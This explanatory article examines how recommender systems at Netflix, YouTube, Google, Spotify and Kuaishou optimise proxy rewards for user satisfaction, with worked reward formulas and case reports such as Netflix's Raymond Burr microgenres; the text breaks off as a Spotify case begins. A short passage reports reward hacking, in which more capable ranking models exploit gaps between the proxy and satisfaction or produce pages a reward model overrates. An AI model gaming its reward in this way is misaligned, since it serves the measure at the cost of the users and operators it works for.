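# Proxy optimisation and unexplained behaviour in recommender systems

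## What a recommender system does and why it needs a proxy

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Netflix uses one to fill its home page, Spotify to suggest music and podcasts, and Pinterest to fill a feed of images. The company that runs the system, called the operator, states the system's goal in broad terms, such as keeping members satisfied over the long run. Software cannot observe satisfaction, so operators train and judge their systems on a proxy, which is a measurable quantity used in place of the goal, such as plays or hours watched. Much of the dispute over recommender systems concerns the gap between the goal and the proxy.

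Netflix offered about 7,000 titles in the United States in October 2025 (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, 2025). In *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, both then at Netflix, reported from the company's consumer research that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. They estimated that the recommender system influenced the choice behind about 80 per cent of hours streamed, with search accounting for the rest. Aridor, Chou and colleagues, in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), applied that figure to the nearly 97 billion hours that members watched in the first half of 2026, citing the 2015 paper.

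### One visit to the home page

When a member opens Netflix, the system receives the profile, device, language and time of day. It also uses the profile's record of which titles were played, for how long, and how they were rated. According to its help pages, Netflix also considers the behaviour of members with similar tastes and facts about each title, such as genre and cast, but not age or gender. A new profile has no record, so Netflix asks for a few titles the person likes. Anyone who skips the question starts with a varied and popular set of titles.

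The system then gathers candidate titles. On a service with billions of items, no model can score everything in the moment before the page appears, so faster filters cut the catalogue down first. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model at Netflix, where the catalogue is small enough for the model to score all of it in a single pass.

The ranker is the model that scores each candidate and sorts the candidates by score. The score's meaning depends on how the ranker was trained. *Impatient Bandits* (Maystre et al., 2025) describes a common industry practice of predicting the chance that a user will briefly engage with each item, then displaying the items with the highest chance. If the ranker predicts a 12 per cent chance that the user will play a crime series and a 5 per cent chance for a documentary, the crime series goes first.

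A streaming home page is a grid, though, so the service has to choose the rows as well as the titles. In 2015 a Netflix page had about 40 rows of up to 75 titles each, and different rankers filled different rows. The one behind "Continue Watching" estimated whether a member meant to resume a half-finished programme, while the "Because You Watched" rows started from a single title. Another algorithm picked the rows from tens of thousands of candidates. It balanced relevance against variety, because several people often share an account and the same person wants different things on different nights. Zielnicki and colleagues report that most users engage with recommendations in the first five titles of the first five rows, and that the vast majority of engagement from recommendations falls within the first ten titles of the first ten rows.

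Our member plays the crime series for 50 minutes. Netflix logs the play, its length, and the other titles it displayed that the member ignored. Such recorded activity (plays, clicks, likes, skips, time spent) is called engagement. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a visit becomes a training example made up of the context, the page that Netflix displayed, and the feedback. A formula turns the feedback into a reward, which is the number the system is trained to increase. The simplest reward is 1 if the member plays the title and 0 otherwise. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) treats that version as a baseline, and Netflix's own reward also uses signals such as completion and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

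*GenPage* is an attempt to replace most of this pipeline with a single transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The transformer generates the whole page row by row and title by title. This design merges the pipeline's stages but keeps the logging and the reward. In a live test against the older system, it raised Netflix's core engagement metric by 0.24 per cent and cut page-serving time by 20 per cent.

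Users can play a title from the home page only if it appears there, so the training data depend on what the previous model recommended. This is a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour becomes the training data for new recommendations. In 2015, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt acknowledged a "strong positive feedback loop" at Netflix and added that most of the company's statistical models did not account for it.

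### Why operators cannot optimise the goal directly

*Deep learning for recommender systems* (Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, 2021) describes the main task of the Netflix system as helping members find things they will watch and enjoy, so as to maximise their long-term satisfaction. It calls this satisfaction "subjective and hard to measure". A play shows that someone started a title, but not whether they enjoyed it. People finish series out of habit and abandon good films because the baby woke up. A thumbs-up is better evidence of enjoyment, but many members never give one.

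Retention, meaning whether members keep paying, is the closest thing to satisfaction that Netflix can observe. It is a sensible stand-in for a subscription business, since unhappy members can cancel, but it is a very poor training signal. In 2015, a low single-digit percentage of members cancelled each month, and many of those cancellations were due to failed payments rather than decisions to leave. Nearly all members therefore produce the same outcome in a given month, whatever they saw. The outcome also arrives late, after many visits and hundreds of displayed titles, and any single title shown has almost no influence on it.

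Pinterest is free to use, so its operator cares about people coming back, and it ran into the same problem. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes return signals as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to any one recommendation. Among users who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks, about 4 per cent became active on at least three days a week for the next two. The ideal objective is easy to write down. It adds 1 for each recommendation if the user returns within some period afterwards, and 0 otherwise. But it is hard to get enough informative 1s and 0s, and to know which recommendation deserves credit for a return.

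Even measuring the effect of a whole new algorithm on retention is hard. The standard tool is the A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a system and compares the results. Netflix's tests in 2015 typically lasted two to six months. With n members in each group and a share p of them staying subscribed, the smallest difference in retention that such a test can separate from chance is roughly

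1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that if half the members stay, detecting a difference in retention of 0.1 percentage points takes about 2 million members per group. At 97 per cent retention, which is closer to Netflix's monthly rate, the same formula gives about 220,000. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so at that rate detecting a difference of 0.01 percentage points would take about 22 million members per group, and Netflix had a little over 65 million members in total. Moving retention by even 0.1 points took "a very meaningful improvement", so the effects of most changes to the algorithms would have been too small to detect.

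Viewing time responds sooner and more visibly than retention, and the company had observed that improvements in the two were strongly correlated. This makes viewing time a reasonable proxy, as long as the correlation holds for the next change as well as for past ones.

Recommender systems use one proxy as the reward during training and another, usually slower and broader, to decide which version wins the A/B test and goes live. The second can catch some failures of the first. Pan and colleagues report that models with better scores on historical data often had flat or negative results in live tests. Human judgement is a poor substitute for either proxy. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt printed two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*, and the list that people tend to find more relevant, which includes the original British series, did worse in testing than one that favoured popular shows more strongly.

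The choice of proxy also settles questions that the goal leaves open. For example, the goal of "long-term satisfaction" doesn't specify whether a good film should count as much as a good series with 60 hour-long episodes, so an engineer has to decide. In Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's view, counting hours gives the series far too much credit, and counting distinct titles perhaps overcorrects in favour of films. Steck and colleagues warn that the link between proxy and goal may hold only within a certain range, and that a more powerful model given the wrong problem will solve that problem more accurately.

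### From star ratings to viewing data

Netflix's early proxies were film ratings and the error in predicting them. The company began by renting DVDs by post, and in 2000 it introduced Cinematch, an algorithm that used members' ratings to predict how much each of them would like a film. It added five-star ratings a year later. The engineers judged Cinematch by its root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. In 2006 Netflix launched the Netflix Prize, offering a million dollars to any team that could reduce this error by ten per cent.

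Ratings also served as a business measure. In *A Brief History of Netflix Personalization*, a former vice president of product who writes as Gib recalls that retention took years to move, so Netflix tracked the share of new members who rated at least 50 films in their first two months. The theory was that people who rated that many films must value the recommendations they got in return. The share grew steadily, which persuaded the company to keep investing, but it dipped in 2011. By then most members were streaming, and Netflix could see whether they kept watching or stopped, so it no longer needed as many ratings, and the proxy could have fallen without any change in satisfaction.

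With DVDs, a rating had been the main sign that a member had watched the disc. Streaming also recorded the device, the time of day, how intensively members watched and which recommendations they passed over. By 2015, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that the days of star ratings were long past. The new data were far more plentiful, and they were also a different sort of evidence, because members choose a film before seeing it and rate it afterwards.

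### "The algorithm did it"

When a home page fills up with crime series, people tend to say that the algorithm did it. They could mean an objective that someone chose, a fault in the software or a pattern that nobody chose, and each has a different remedy.

Sometimes the operator chose the result. Li and colleagues describe rewards designed to rebalance exposure between films, games, live events and podcasts to meet business objectives. If a member sees more games after such an adjustment, the increase comes from a company policy, and undoing it means changing that policy.

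A fault occurs when software does something its developers did not intend. For example, a logging error might record every autoplayed trailer as a play. The ranker would then increasingly favour titles with trailers until someone repaired the log and retrained the model.

In other cases all the code works as written, but the system's output still shows a regular pattern that nobody specified. This is emergent behaviour, and it arises from the system's parts, data and users together. Aridor and colleagues describe a 60-day Netflix test in early 2025, covering about 8.5 million people, in which the company froze the algorithms for one group of subscribers while another group received every update. The updates shifted recommendations and plays from the most popular 5 per cent of titles towards titles in the middle of the popularity range, although no update had targeted titles by popularity.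 In offline experiments on *GenPage*, one training method similarly made pages more diverse even though diversity was not part of the objective.

Neither result is sinister. A plausible explanation for the first is that a ranker with weak evidence about a member's tastes recommends popular titles, and better models need less evidence. An effect is unexplained if the operator cannot state its cause when it is noticed. One example is the surplus of Netflix genre labels naming the stars of the old courtroom drama *Perry Mason*. Such an effect may turn out to be emergent behaviour or an ordinary fault. If an operator discovers a side effect, could remove it, and keeps it because it raises viewing hours, the effect becomes close to a deliberate choice.

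### Who could observe what, and compared with what

The 80 per cent figure is the share of viewing hours that recommendations influenced. It does not measure how much viewing would be lost without the recommender system. Using a statistical model of two million Netflix users, Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that engagement would fall by 12 per cent if a simple popularity ranking replaced the system, and by 16 per cent if the recommendations were random. These estimates are compatible with the 80 per cent figure because people would still have found plenty to watch under either alternative.

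Engineers who write papers about their own systems can see the objective and the logs, but they publish what their employers allow and usually compare a new model only with last year's. Company experiments benefit greatly from random assignment and access to retention data, but companies also control which results are published. Journalists and staff report oddities that no paper would mention, often without any comparison. In theory and simulation, researchers can observe everything and rerun the system with one thing changed, but they must assume how users behave. Artificial music markets test real people in a similarly controlled setting. Published code lets outsiders read parts of the objective, usually without the data that shaped the model. Researchers who study the inside of trained models can alter one component and compare the models' responses.

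Outsiders can also audit a system, testing its behaviour by comparing what an account receives with a baseline such as a chronological feed, but they rarely learn whether anyone was satisfied. Records of viewing, listening and payment cover whole markets over many years, but there is seldom a similar market without recommender systems for comparison. Regulators can sometimes demand internal documents and data that other outsiders don't have.

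## What companies say they optimise: evidence from their engineering papers

Netflix engineers treat each visit to the home page as a contextual bandit problem. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines learns what a machine pays only by pulling its lever, and in the contextual version the gambler also gets some information before each pull. At Netflix, the information is the member's history and the circumstances of the visit, the pull is the choice of what to recommend, and the payout is a reward computed from what the member does next. Pan and colleagues use records of past visits to train a policy, which is a rule for choosing recommendations in a given context. If x is the context, π(x) the recommendation that the policy makes and r the reward, the aim is to

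maximise E[r(x, π(x))]

where E stands for the average over visits.

Netflix observes rewards only for the recommendations it showed. The bandit model also treats each visit separately, so if tonight's recommendation makes a member more likely to open the app next week, that effect counts only if someone has built it into the reward, r. The reward therefore has to account for almost all of the company's long-term goals.

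### Turning plays into numbers

Pan and colleagues call optimising retention alone impractical. Retention varies too little to serve as r. It is also still a proxy, though a better one than clicks, because it can rise for reasons unrelated to satisfaction. Todd Yellin of Netflix said on The Customer Confidential Podcast that some subscription services hide their cancel button, and the product manager responsible can then report that retention rose.

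Netflix instead uses a proxy reward of the form

r(user, item) = f(play, complete, thumb)

In Pan and colleagues' example, a member plays the series *One Piece*, finishes it and gives it a thumbs-up. They do not publish f, which is the difficult part. Wang and colleagues, who built *GenPage*, reveal a little about how they rank outcomes. A series binge-watched in one night earns a higher reward than a film watched for ten minutes, and an abandoned title earns a negative reward. A page's reward is the sum of the rewards for the titles displayed on it.

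*GenPage* and *GenRec* both take their rewards from a system that Tang, Pan, Wang and Basilico presented at a 2023 conference in *Reward innovation for long-term member satisfaction*. Netflix has since tried replacing its rankers with very different models while still using this system to define a good outcome.

The same action can mean different things. When Netflix retired its five-star ratings, its *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* explained that a thumbs-down means the member isn't interested in watching a title and Netflix should stop suggesting it. But someone who presses thumbs-down after spending three weeks finishing a series was interested enough to watch all of it, and probably regrets it. A reward based only on hours watched would count this as a success, while one that includes the thumbs-down can at least register the regret.

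Binge-watching is harder to interpret. *GenPage* treats it as a sign of stronger satisfaction. Li and colleagues, writing about *GenRec* two months later, warn that a model trained on raw viewing might "over-recommend binge-watching over discovery". Their reward models score viewing more highly when it brings members back, leads them into other parts of the catalogue or keeps them engaged over time. The two positions are compatible, since a company can take a binge as a sign that a member likes a series without wanting binges to dominate the service. Someone still has to decide how much to encourage binge-watching and how much to encourage discovery.

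To train on these rewards, *GenPage* splits each one into a sign and a size. The sign supplies a label y, which is 1 for a positive reward and 0 for a negative one, and the size supplies a weight. If p is the model's estimate that the label is 1, the training loss for one displayed title is

loss = −|r| × [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Training reduces the total loss, so examples with large rewards influence the model more. For a set of identical situations, the loss is smallest when the odds p/(1 − p) equal the sum of the positive rewards divided by the combined size of the negative ones. A title can therefore score highly because many viewers were mildly pleased or because a few were delighted. *GenRec* similarly multiplies the loss on each training example by a weight derived from several reward models, so viewing that scores highly on those models has more influence.

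Some preferences enter the system without passing through the reward. The *GenPage* engineers add randomly drawn titles to the training data as negative examples. A rarely displayed title appears as a negative example far more often than as a success, so the model scores it lower. Wang and colleagues call this built-in preference for popular titles a popularity prior, and they want it because the model would otherwise confidently promote obscure titles on very little evidence. That seems a good reason, but someone who read only the reward formula would not learn about the preference. The engineers can also pin a row, such as popular games, to the second position on the page by blocking every alternative there, whatever the scores.

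### What is a finish worth?

An invented example makes the role of f easier to see. Title A has a 0.30 chance of being played and a 0.06 chance of being finished. Title B has a 0.20 chance of being played and a 0.12 chance of being finished. The reward is 1 for a play plus w for a finish, so the expected rewards are

A: 0.30 + 0.06w

B: 0.20 + 0.12w

The two are equal when 0.10 = 0.06w, which gives w = 1.67.

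| Weight on a finish (w) | Expected reward of A | Expected reward of B | Title ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.32 | A |
| 1.67 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Tie |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.56 | B |

The titles and the audience are the same in every row. Out of 100 members who see A, 30 start it and 6 finish. Out of 100 who see B, 20 start it and 12 finish. Showing B instead of A therefore loses ten starts and gains six finishes, and w determines whether that is a good trade. More viewing data would improve the estimates of the four probabilities, but it would not determine how many starts a finish is worth.

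Adding a penalty for abandonment requires another such decision. Of the 30 people who start A, 24 don't finish, compared with 8 of the 20 who start B. Suppose w is 1, so that A leads, and each unfinished play now carries a penalty c. A then scores 0.36 − 0.24c and B scores 0.32 − 0.08c, so B leads once c exceeds 0.25. Whether c should be that high depends on whether one thinks the 24 people who didn't finish A wasted an evening or enjoyed trying something and moved on.

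A company could set w empirically by measuring how strongly plays and finishes each predicted retention among past members. This is a sensible method, and operators do test whether their proxies predict retention. It yields the best w for predicting retention, but it still depends on the company's decision that retention is what matters. The weight is also based on an average over members. People who finish things may already be more likely to keep their subscriptions, in which case nudging everyone else towards B would do little for retention.

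### Rewards that arrive late

A member can take weeks to finish a series. If Netflix waited for the result before training on it, the model would go stale, and Pan and colleagues say that a stale model is particularly bad at recommending new titles. So for each recent recommendation, a separate model uses what the member has done so far to estimate what they will do later, and the reward formula uses these estimates in place of the missing feedback.

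Suppose w is 2 and a member watches one episode of a recommended series. If the predicted chance of finishing is 0.3, the provisional reward is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. Five episodes later, the prediction might be 0.8, which would raise the reward to 2.6. The final reward is 3 if the member finishes the series and 1 if not.

Pan and colleagues prefer to define Netflix's reward in terms of predicted feedback, rather than directly in terms of the early behaviour used to predict it. Their reason is that people can reason about a simple rule such as "a thumbs-up is worth this much", whereas it may take a complex neural network to capture the link between a first evening's viewing and an eventual thumbs-up. They add that predicted feedback can help correct for biases in who gives feedback.

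The method also predicts feedback that members will never give. If a member finishes a series without pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the system can assign a probable rating. This works if members who don't rate feel much the same as members who do after similar viewing. But people who rate things may well have stronger opinions than people who don't, and the logs alone are not enough to tell whether they do.

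### A better model with a worse result

Pan and colleagues call the revision of f "reward engineering". Someone forms a hypothesis about what signals satisfaction, writes a new proxy reward, trains a new policy on it and runs an A/B test. They often find that a model that predicts the proxy reward better on historical data does no better, or worse, in the live test.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the proxy was usually at fault. The old model was too weak to exploit the differences between the proxy and satisfaction, but the new one can. If f gives too much credit for starting a title, for instance, a model that gets better at predicting starts will find more titles that people start and regret. The researchers therefore insist that the model's improvement is genuine, and recommend adjusting the reward until the better model also does better in the live test.

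This is a frank admission from a company about its own product, and it fits Steck and colleagues' warning about more powerful models. But the company describes the problem only in general terms, without naming a model or reporting how large the effect was or how often it happened. The diagnosis is also hard to check from outside. A new model can disappoint in a live test because the historical data reflect the old model's choices, and changing the reward might fix the result even if the original reward wasn't the cause. "Satisfaction" here means the metrics in the A/B test, which are themselves proxies.

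*GenPage* reports that its new model increased engagement in a live test but also caused unintended shifts in the balance between new and established titles, between series and films, and between higher- and lower-quality viewing. Wang and colleagues suspected but had not yet confirmed that the model personalises more precisely and so exposes parts of the inherited system, including the reward, that no longer suit it.

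The same team is working on a version that optimises the page as a whole, using a second model, the reward model, to predict the reward of pages that no member has seen. They worry about reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce pages that the reward model overrates. To limit this, they penalise the policy for producing pages too unlike Netflix's existing ones, where the reward model is most reliable. They also concede that their offline evaluation is "largely circular", since they use the same reward model to train the policy and to grade its pages. Netflix had not tested this version on members when the paper appeared.

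### Minutes at YouTube

YouTube had earlier published a much simpler objective. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), Covington, Adams and Sargin trained a ranker to predict how long a user would watch each video if YouTube displayed it. They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and weighted each display that led to a click by the time the user spent watching. Displays without a click had a weight of one.

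Suppose YouTube displays a video N times and k users click, watching for T₁, T₂, … Tₖ minutes. The loss is smallest when the model's odds of a click are

odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

If clicks are rare, N − k is close to N, so the odds are close to the total minutes watched divided by the number of displays. The ranker can sort directly by this expected watch time per display.

In an invented example, two videos are each displayed 1,000 times. The first has a lurid thumbnail and gets 50 clicks averaging 6 minutes of viewing, so the odds are 300/950, or 0.32. The second gets 20 clicks averaging 20 minutes, so the odds are 400/980, or 0.41. Ranking by clicks would put the first video higher, while ranking by watch time puts the second higher. This is an improvement if the worry is clickbait. But the formula also allows longer videos to score higher than short ones, and it counts a minute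 of irritated watching the same as a minute of enjoyment.

The sign-and-size training in *GenPage* closely resembles this method. The main difference is that YouTube's weights were minutes, which anyone can interpret, while Netflix's come from a reward system that only Netflix can inspect. YouTube later added satisfaction surveys to its behavioural signals, and by 2026 Google had adapted a large language model to recommend at YouTube's scale, according to Li and colleagues' survey of the field in *GenRec*.

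### Habits that predict a return

Another approach is to find and reward habits that precede the outcome the operator wants. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, did this at Google, on an unnamed platform with billions of users. They defined a better long-term experience as visiting more often. Among 2 million infrequent visitors, only about 2.3 per cent had become frequent visitors after five months. In a ten-month analysis, those who became frequent visitors took about 15 weeks on average.

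The researchers measured what users did in the first four weeks and trained a model to predict who would become a frequent visitor five months into the study. As predictors, they tested the variety of topics, repeat viewing, the share of items that a user mostly finished, and the time between visits to different pages. Given one user who became a frequent visitor and one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher score about 69 per cent of the time. When the researchers compared only users who had consumed similar numbers of items at the start, the figure fell to between 57 and 63 per cent, where chance would give 50. So a good part of the original result seems to have come from users who consumed more at the start and kept visiting often.

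Two habits stood out across these groups, variety of topics and short gaps between visits to the home page. The team built each into the reward. For variety they used entropy, which is high when a user's viewing spreads evenly over many topics:

D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of viewing in topic i over two weeks. The original reward R₀ for an item then becomes

R = R₀ × exp[5 × (D after − D before)]

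The number 5 sets the strength of the effect. Suppose a user has watched eight cookery videos and two football videos. Another cookery video lowers the entropy slightly, so its reward is multiplied by 0.88. A first astronomy video raises the entropy, so its reward is multiplied by 3.7. If the user ignores the astronomy video, the reward is zero, so the system is rewarded for variety only when the user watches it.

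The home-page version multiplies the original reward by 1 + c if the user comes back to the home page within a set time and watches something properly. The team tried 5, 10 and 20 for c, and 10 worked best, which multiplies the reward by eleven.

The second habit may be weak evidence about users' experience. Visiting the home page often is already part of being a frequent visitor, and people return quickly both to things they enjoy and to things they find hard to stop using. The team also argued that a habit which predicts returning well in many groups is more likely to cause it, but a shared trait such as having a lot of free time could produce the same pattern. The live tests are stronger evidence because the team assigned users at random. Rewarding variety raised a measure of overall enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visits, and the gap widened as the test went on. Rewarding quick returns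 raised visiting frequency, mostly among infrequent users, along with the number of items that counted as satisfying. These results support the claim that the rewards change behaviour as intended. However, the researchers defined more visits as a better experience, and the tests could not show whether that definition was right.

Spotify's researchers worked on the related problem of discovering quickly whether new audio content will hold an audience for weeks. A podcast's value to a service depends on how many people try it and how often they come back. If 10 per cent of users who are recommended a podcast try it and then listen on two days on average, each recommendation brings 0.2 listening days. If 5 per cent try another podcast but listen on eight days on average, each recommendation brings 0.4. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* reports substantial gains from rewarding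 a podcast recommender for outcomes over weeks or months.

The drawback is that the service must wait weeks to find out which podcast is which. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) set this up as a bandit problem with delayed rewards, and *Impatient Bandits* develops the solution. The system starts with a belief about how well a new item will do, based on past items, and revises the belief as early signs come in. In the simplest version of such a calculation, with one early signal S and one final reward R that both follow bell curves, the revised estimate is

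E[R | S] = mean of R + ρ × (σR / σS) × (S − mean of S)

where ρ is the correlation between the two among past items and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Say that past podcasts brought new listeners back on 10 days on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and that first-week listening averaged 2 days, with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is 0.8. A new podcast that gets 3 days in its first week then has an expected total of 13.2 days, and the standard deviation of the forecast shrinks from 4 to 2.4. Economists call a prediction of a slow outcome from several fast ones a surrogate index.

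The researchers proved a limit on how much worse the method performs than always knowing the best content. The limit depends on how informative the early signals are. In an A/B test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, the method beat both relying on short-term proxies and waiting for the full result. These results depend on correlations from past content holding for new content. For example, a podcast that releases one episode a month would look like a failure after a week if the past content was mostly daily shows.

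### Asking the viewer

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks viewers directly whether they are satisfied. A small panel at the bottom of the player shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the answers satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain.

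The company attaches the question to only about 0.5 per cent of video views, because it interrupts people, and fewer than 2 per cent of those who see it respond. That leaves under 100 answers for every million views. The answers would have little effect if engineers simply added them to the training data, because the clicks and watch times from the other views would far outnumber them.

The team therefore trains on the two kinds of evidence separately. For two videos i and j where behaviour favours i, the main ranker gives scores yᵢ and yⱼ, and the loss is

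L(main) = −log σ(yᵢ − yⱼ)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the ranker puts i further above j. A second network learns from the questionnaires with a loss of the same form, L(satisfaction), applied to pairs in which one video got a better answer. The engineers stop each loss from altering the other's parameters, so the rare answers have a part of the model to themselves.

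A third loss carries the answers over to the main ranker. It comes from direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on human comparisons:

L(preference) = −log σ(β × [log(π⁺/ρ⁺) − log(π⁻/ρ⁻)])

Here π is the main ranker's output and ρ the questionnaire network's output. The plus sign marks the video with the better answer, the minus sign marks the other, and β is 0.1. The loss falls when the main ranker separates the two videos more strongly than the questionnaire network does. The total is

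L = L(main) + λ₁ × L(satisfaction) + λ₂ × L(preference)

and λ₂ determines how far a viewer's stated opinion can push against everybody's recorded behaviour. It is the same kind of judgement as w in the example of titles A and B.

In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app, the share of satisfied answers rose by 0.93 and 0.53 per cent, and the share of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65 and 1.13 per cent. Watch time rose by 0.56 and 0.46 per cent, and the seven-day retention measure rose by about 0.04 per cent. Satisfaction and engagement rose together, which counts against the common assumption that a company must sacrifice one for the other. Li and colleagues interpret the rise in engagement as a sign of sustained value to users, but a week is too short to show that.

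Questionnaires also leave out some people, because the question appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half the video. Anyone who swipes away in disgust after three seconds never gets to answer. The Kuaishou team deliberately worded the question to ask about the experience of the moment, as distinct from lasting interests or values. But a person can be satisfied with each of 200 videos and still be unhappy about having watched so many. An honest answer about one video is better evidence than a click, but it is still a proxy for long-term satisfaction.

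### What the papers leave out

These papers are good evidence of how engineers think about rewards, but much weaker evidence of what any live system rewards today. Netflix publishes the inputs to f but not the function itself. *GenRec* combines its losses using three weights that add up to 1, but doesn't give their values. Google's researchers disclose the multipliers 5 and 10 in their formulas, but don't describe the original reward being multiplied. They also withhold the thresholds for counting a user as frequent or an item as properly watched, citing "business-compliance reasons". None of the published formulas discussed above includes a term for royalties or revenue, though either could still affect the ranking elsewhere.

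The outcome measures are similarly vague. *GenPage* raised a "core user engagement metric" that Netflix uses to decide on launches, and Google's variety reward raised "overall enjoyment", but neither paper says how to calculate its measure. The effects can also be tiny. *GenRec*, tested on about 10 per cent of Netflix traffic for four weeks, improved the company's core online metric by 0.006 per cent. Netflix has enough members to tell this gain apart from chance, but it is unclear whether any member would notice it.

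Even the stated goal varies from paper to paper. Pan and colleagues write about lasting enjoyment. *GenRec* aims at long-term "member utility", which it describes as a proxy for satisfaction and retention. Joshi, Kohli and colleagues (2024), in *From Hypothesis to Member Satisfaction*, also from Netflix, say the goal is to "maximize subscription value" by helping members find entertainment they love. These goals are usually compatible, but they conflict for someone who watches one series a year and would be best off subscribing for a month and then leaving.

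Published papers favour successful ideas. Joshi and colleagues explain that Netflix has far more ideas than it can test, so it uses past experiments and statistical analysis of viewing data to pick the promising ones. They warn that Netflix's choices about what to display and members' choices about what to watch can bias this evidence. The chosen ideas go into A/B tests, and a company has little reason to write up those that fail. Pan and colleagues' remark about flat and negative results is valuable because it is unusual, but without a list of all the tests, nobody outside Netflix can tell how often a higher proxy has meant lower satisfaction.

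## Case reports of effects that operators could not explain

Companies seldom publish papers about the unexpected effects of their own systems. Netflix's *GenPage* is unusual in reporting unintended shifts in viewing. Most known cases began when a journalist, a musician or an ordinary user noticed something odd and asked about it. These reports lack the random assignment of an A/B test, but they cover effects that no company had set out to measure.

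### Why Raymond Burr?

In 2014 Netflix was sorting its titles into categories as narrow as "Understated Romantic Road Trip Movies". Alexis Madrigal describes trying to count them in *Netflix Built Its Microgenres By Staring Into The American Soul*. A friend had noticed that the categories' web addresses used consecutive numbers, so Madrigal wrote a script to visit each address and copy the name. It ran for more than 20 hours and collected 76,897 categories.

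Madrigal then counted how many categories named each actor. Raymond Burr, who played the defence lawyer Perry Mason in a 1950s television series, came first, and Bruce Willis came second with 17. Dangerous Minds' *Raymond Burr* lists 19 categories naming Burr, from "Movies starring Raymond Burr" to "Cerebral Suspenseful Dramas starring Raymond Burr". Barbara Hale, Burr's co-star, came seventh among actors. *Netflix, Algorithms, and Hard Working Humans*, an essay on Madrigal's Atlantic article, reports that the most frequent director was Christian I. Nyby II, who had made several Perry Mason television films in the 1980s.

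Madrigal asked Todd Yellin, who had designed the category system, about the puzzle, but Yellin could not explain it either. Yellin said that complexity would always produce such "ghosts in the machine", and that "sometimes we call it a bug and sometimes we call it a feature".

The parts of the system were understood. Netflix paid people to watch films and tag them, and trained them with a 36-page guide. FlowingData's *How Netflix creates movie micro-genres* explains that many tags were scores from 1 to 5, so every film had a romance rating, even those nobody would call romantic. Software then assembled the tags into names in a set order, with adjectives before the genre and the period after it. Madrigal reports that the software combined tags according to several criteria, especially how many films fitted.

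The list of Burr's categories suggests how this could have happened, although this is inference and Netflix has not confirmed it. Eighteen of the 19 names use only four nouns (movies, dramas, thrillers and mysteries) and three adjectives (suspenseful, cerebral and understated). The adjectives occur in six arrangements: none, each one alone, and "suspenseful" paired with either of the others. Combined with the four nouns, these make 24 possible names. The six missing names are those that would call a thriller or a mystery "suspenseful", perhaps because a rule removed redundant wording. The only other category is "Murder Mysteries starring Raymond Burr".

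A single batch of very similar films could produce nearly all of these names. Suppose a category needs at least five films, and one actor has made ten, all of which taggers have marked as cerebral, suspenseful dramas. Every combination of those tags then covers ten films, so every combination becomes a category. Another actor has made 30 films in so many moods and genres that no combination of tags covers more than four of them. That actor gets only one category, "Movies starring" followed by the actor's name. If Netflix listed each Perry Mason television film as a separate title, Burr would have been like the first actor.

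This explanation also accounts for Hale and Nyby, who worked on the same films. A general fondness for Burr would not account for them, since he was also known for the series *Ironside* and for playing the murderous neighbour in *Rear Window*. Bloggers at the time preferred explanations based on taste, although Madrigal counted labels, which can exist whether or not anyone watches the films. *Masonry (#SFWApro)* (2014) collects two of these explanations, that Perry Mason offered something cerebral and understated that Hollywood had neglected, and that viewers liked a legal drama on the side of the defence.

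Netflix could have settled the matter by generating the categories again without the Perry Mason films, or with all of them counted as one title. Nobody appears to have published such a test. It is also unknown whether the extra labels led Netflix to show Burr's films to more people, so the case is evidence of an odd set of labels but not of amplification (extra exposure relative to some baseline).

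Ed Finn's book *What Algorithms Want* (2017), as summarised in *Netflix and Algorithms* (2023), takes the ghosts as a sign that a system of symbols like this one is fundamentally incomplete. *Netflix, Algorithms, and Hard Working Humans* more modestly suggests that the results reflect the ideas in the taggers' guide and the rules for combining tags more than the audience's tastes. The pattern in Burr's 19 names fits this suggestion better than it fits Madrigal's description of software "staring into the American soul". Netflix still has the categories. In 2025, Derschowitz's *The Story Behind Netflix's Secret Category Codes* put the number of codes at more than 36,000, which is less than half of Madrigal's total, though the two counts may not cover the same things.

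### "Strange" and the autoplay switch

A Spotify case was investigated further because someone with access to the logs took an interest. In June 2018 Damon Krukowski, the drummer of the 1980s American indie band Galaxie 500, wrote on his blog that "Strange" had become the band's most popular song on Spotify by a wide margin. The band had never released the song as a single, it had not been especially popular before, and no prominent playlist included it.

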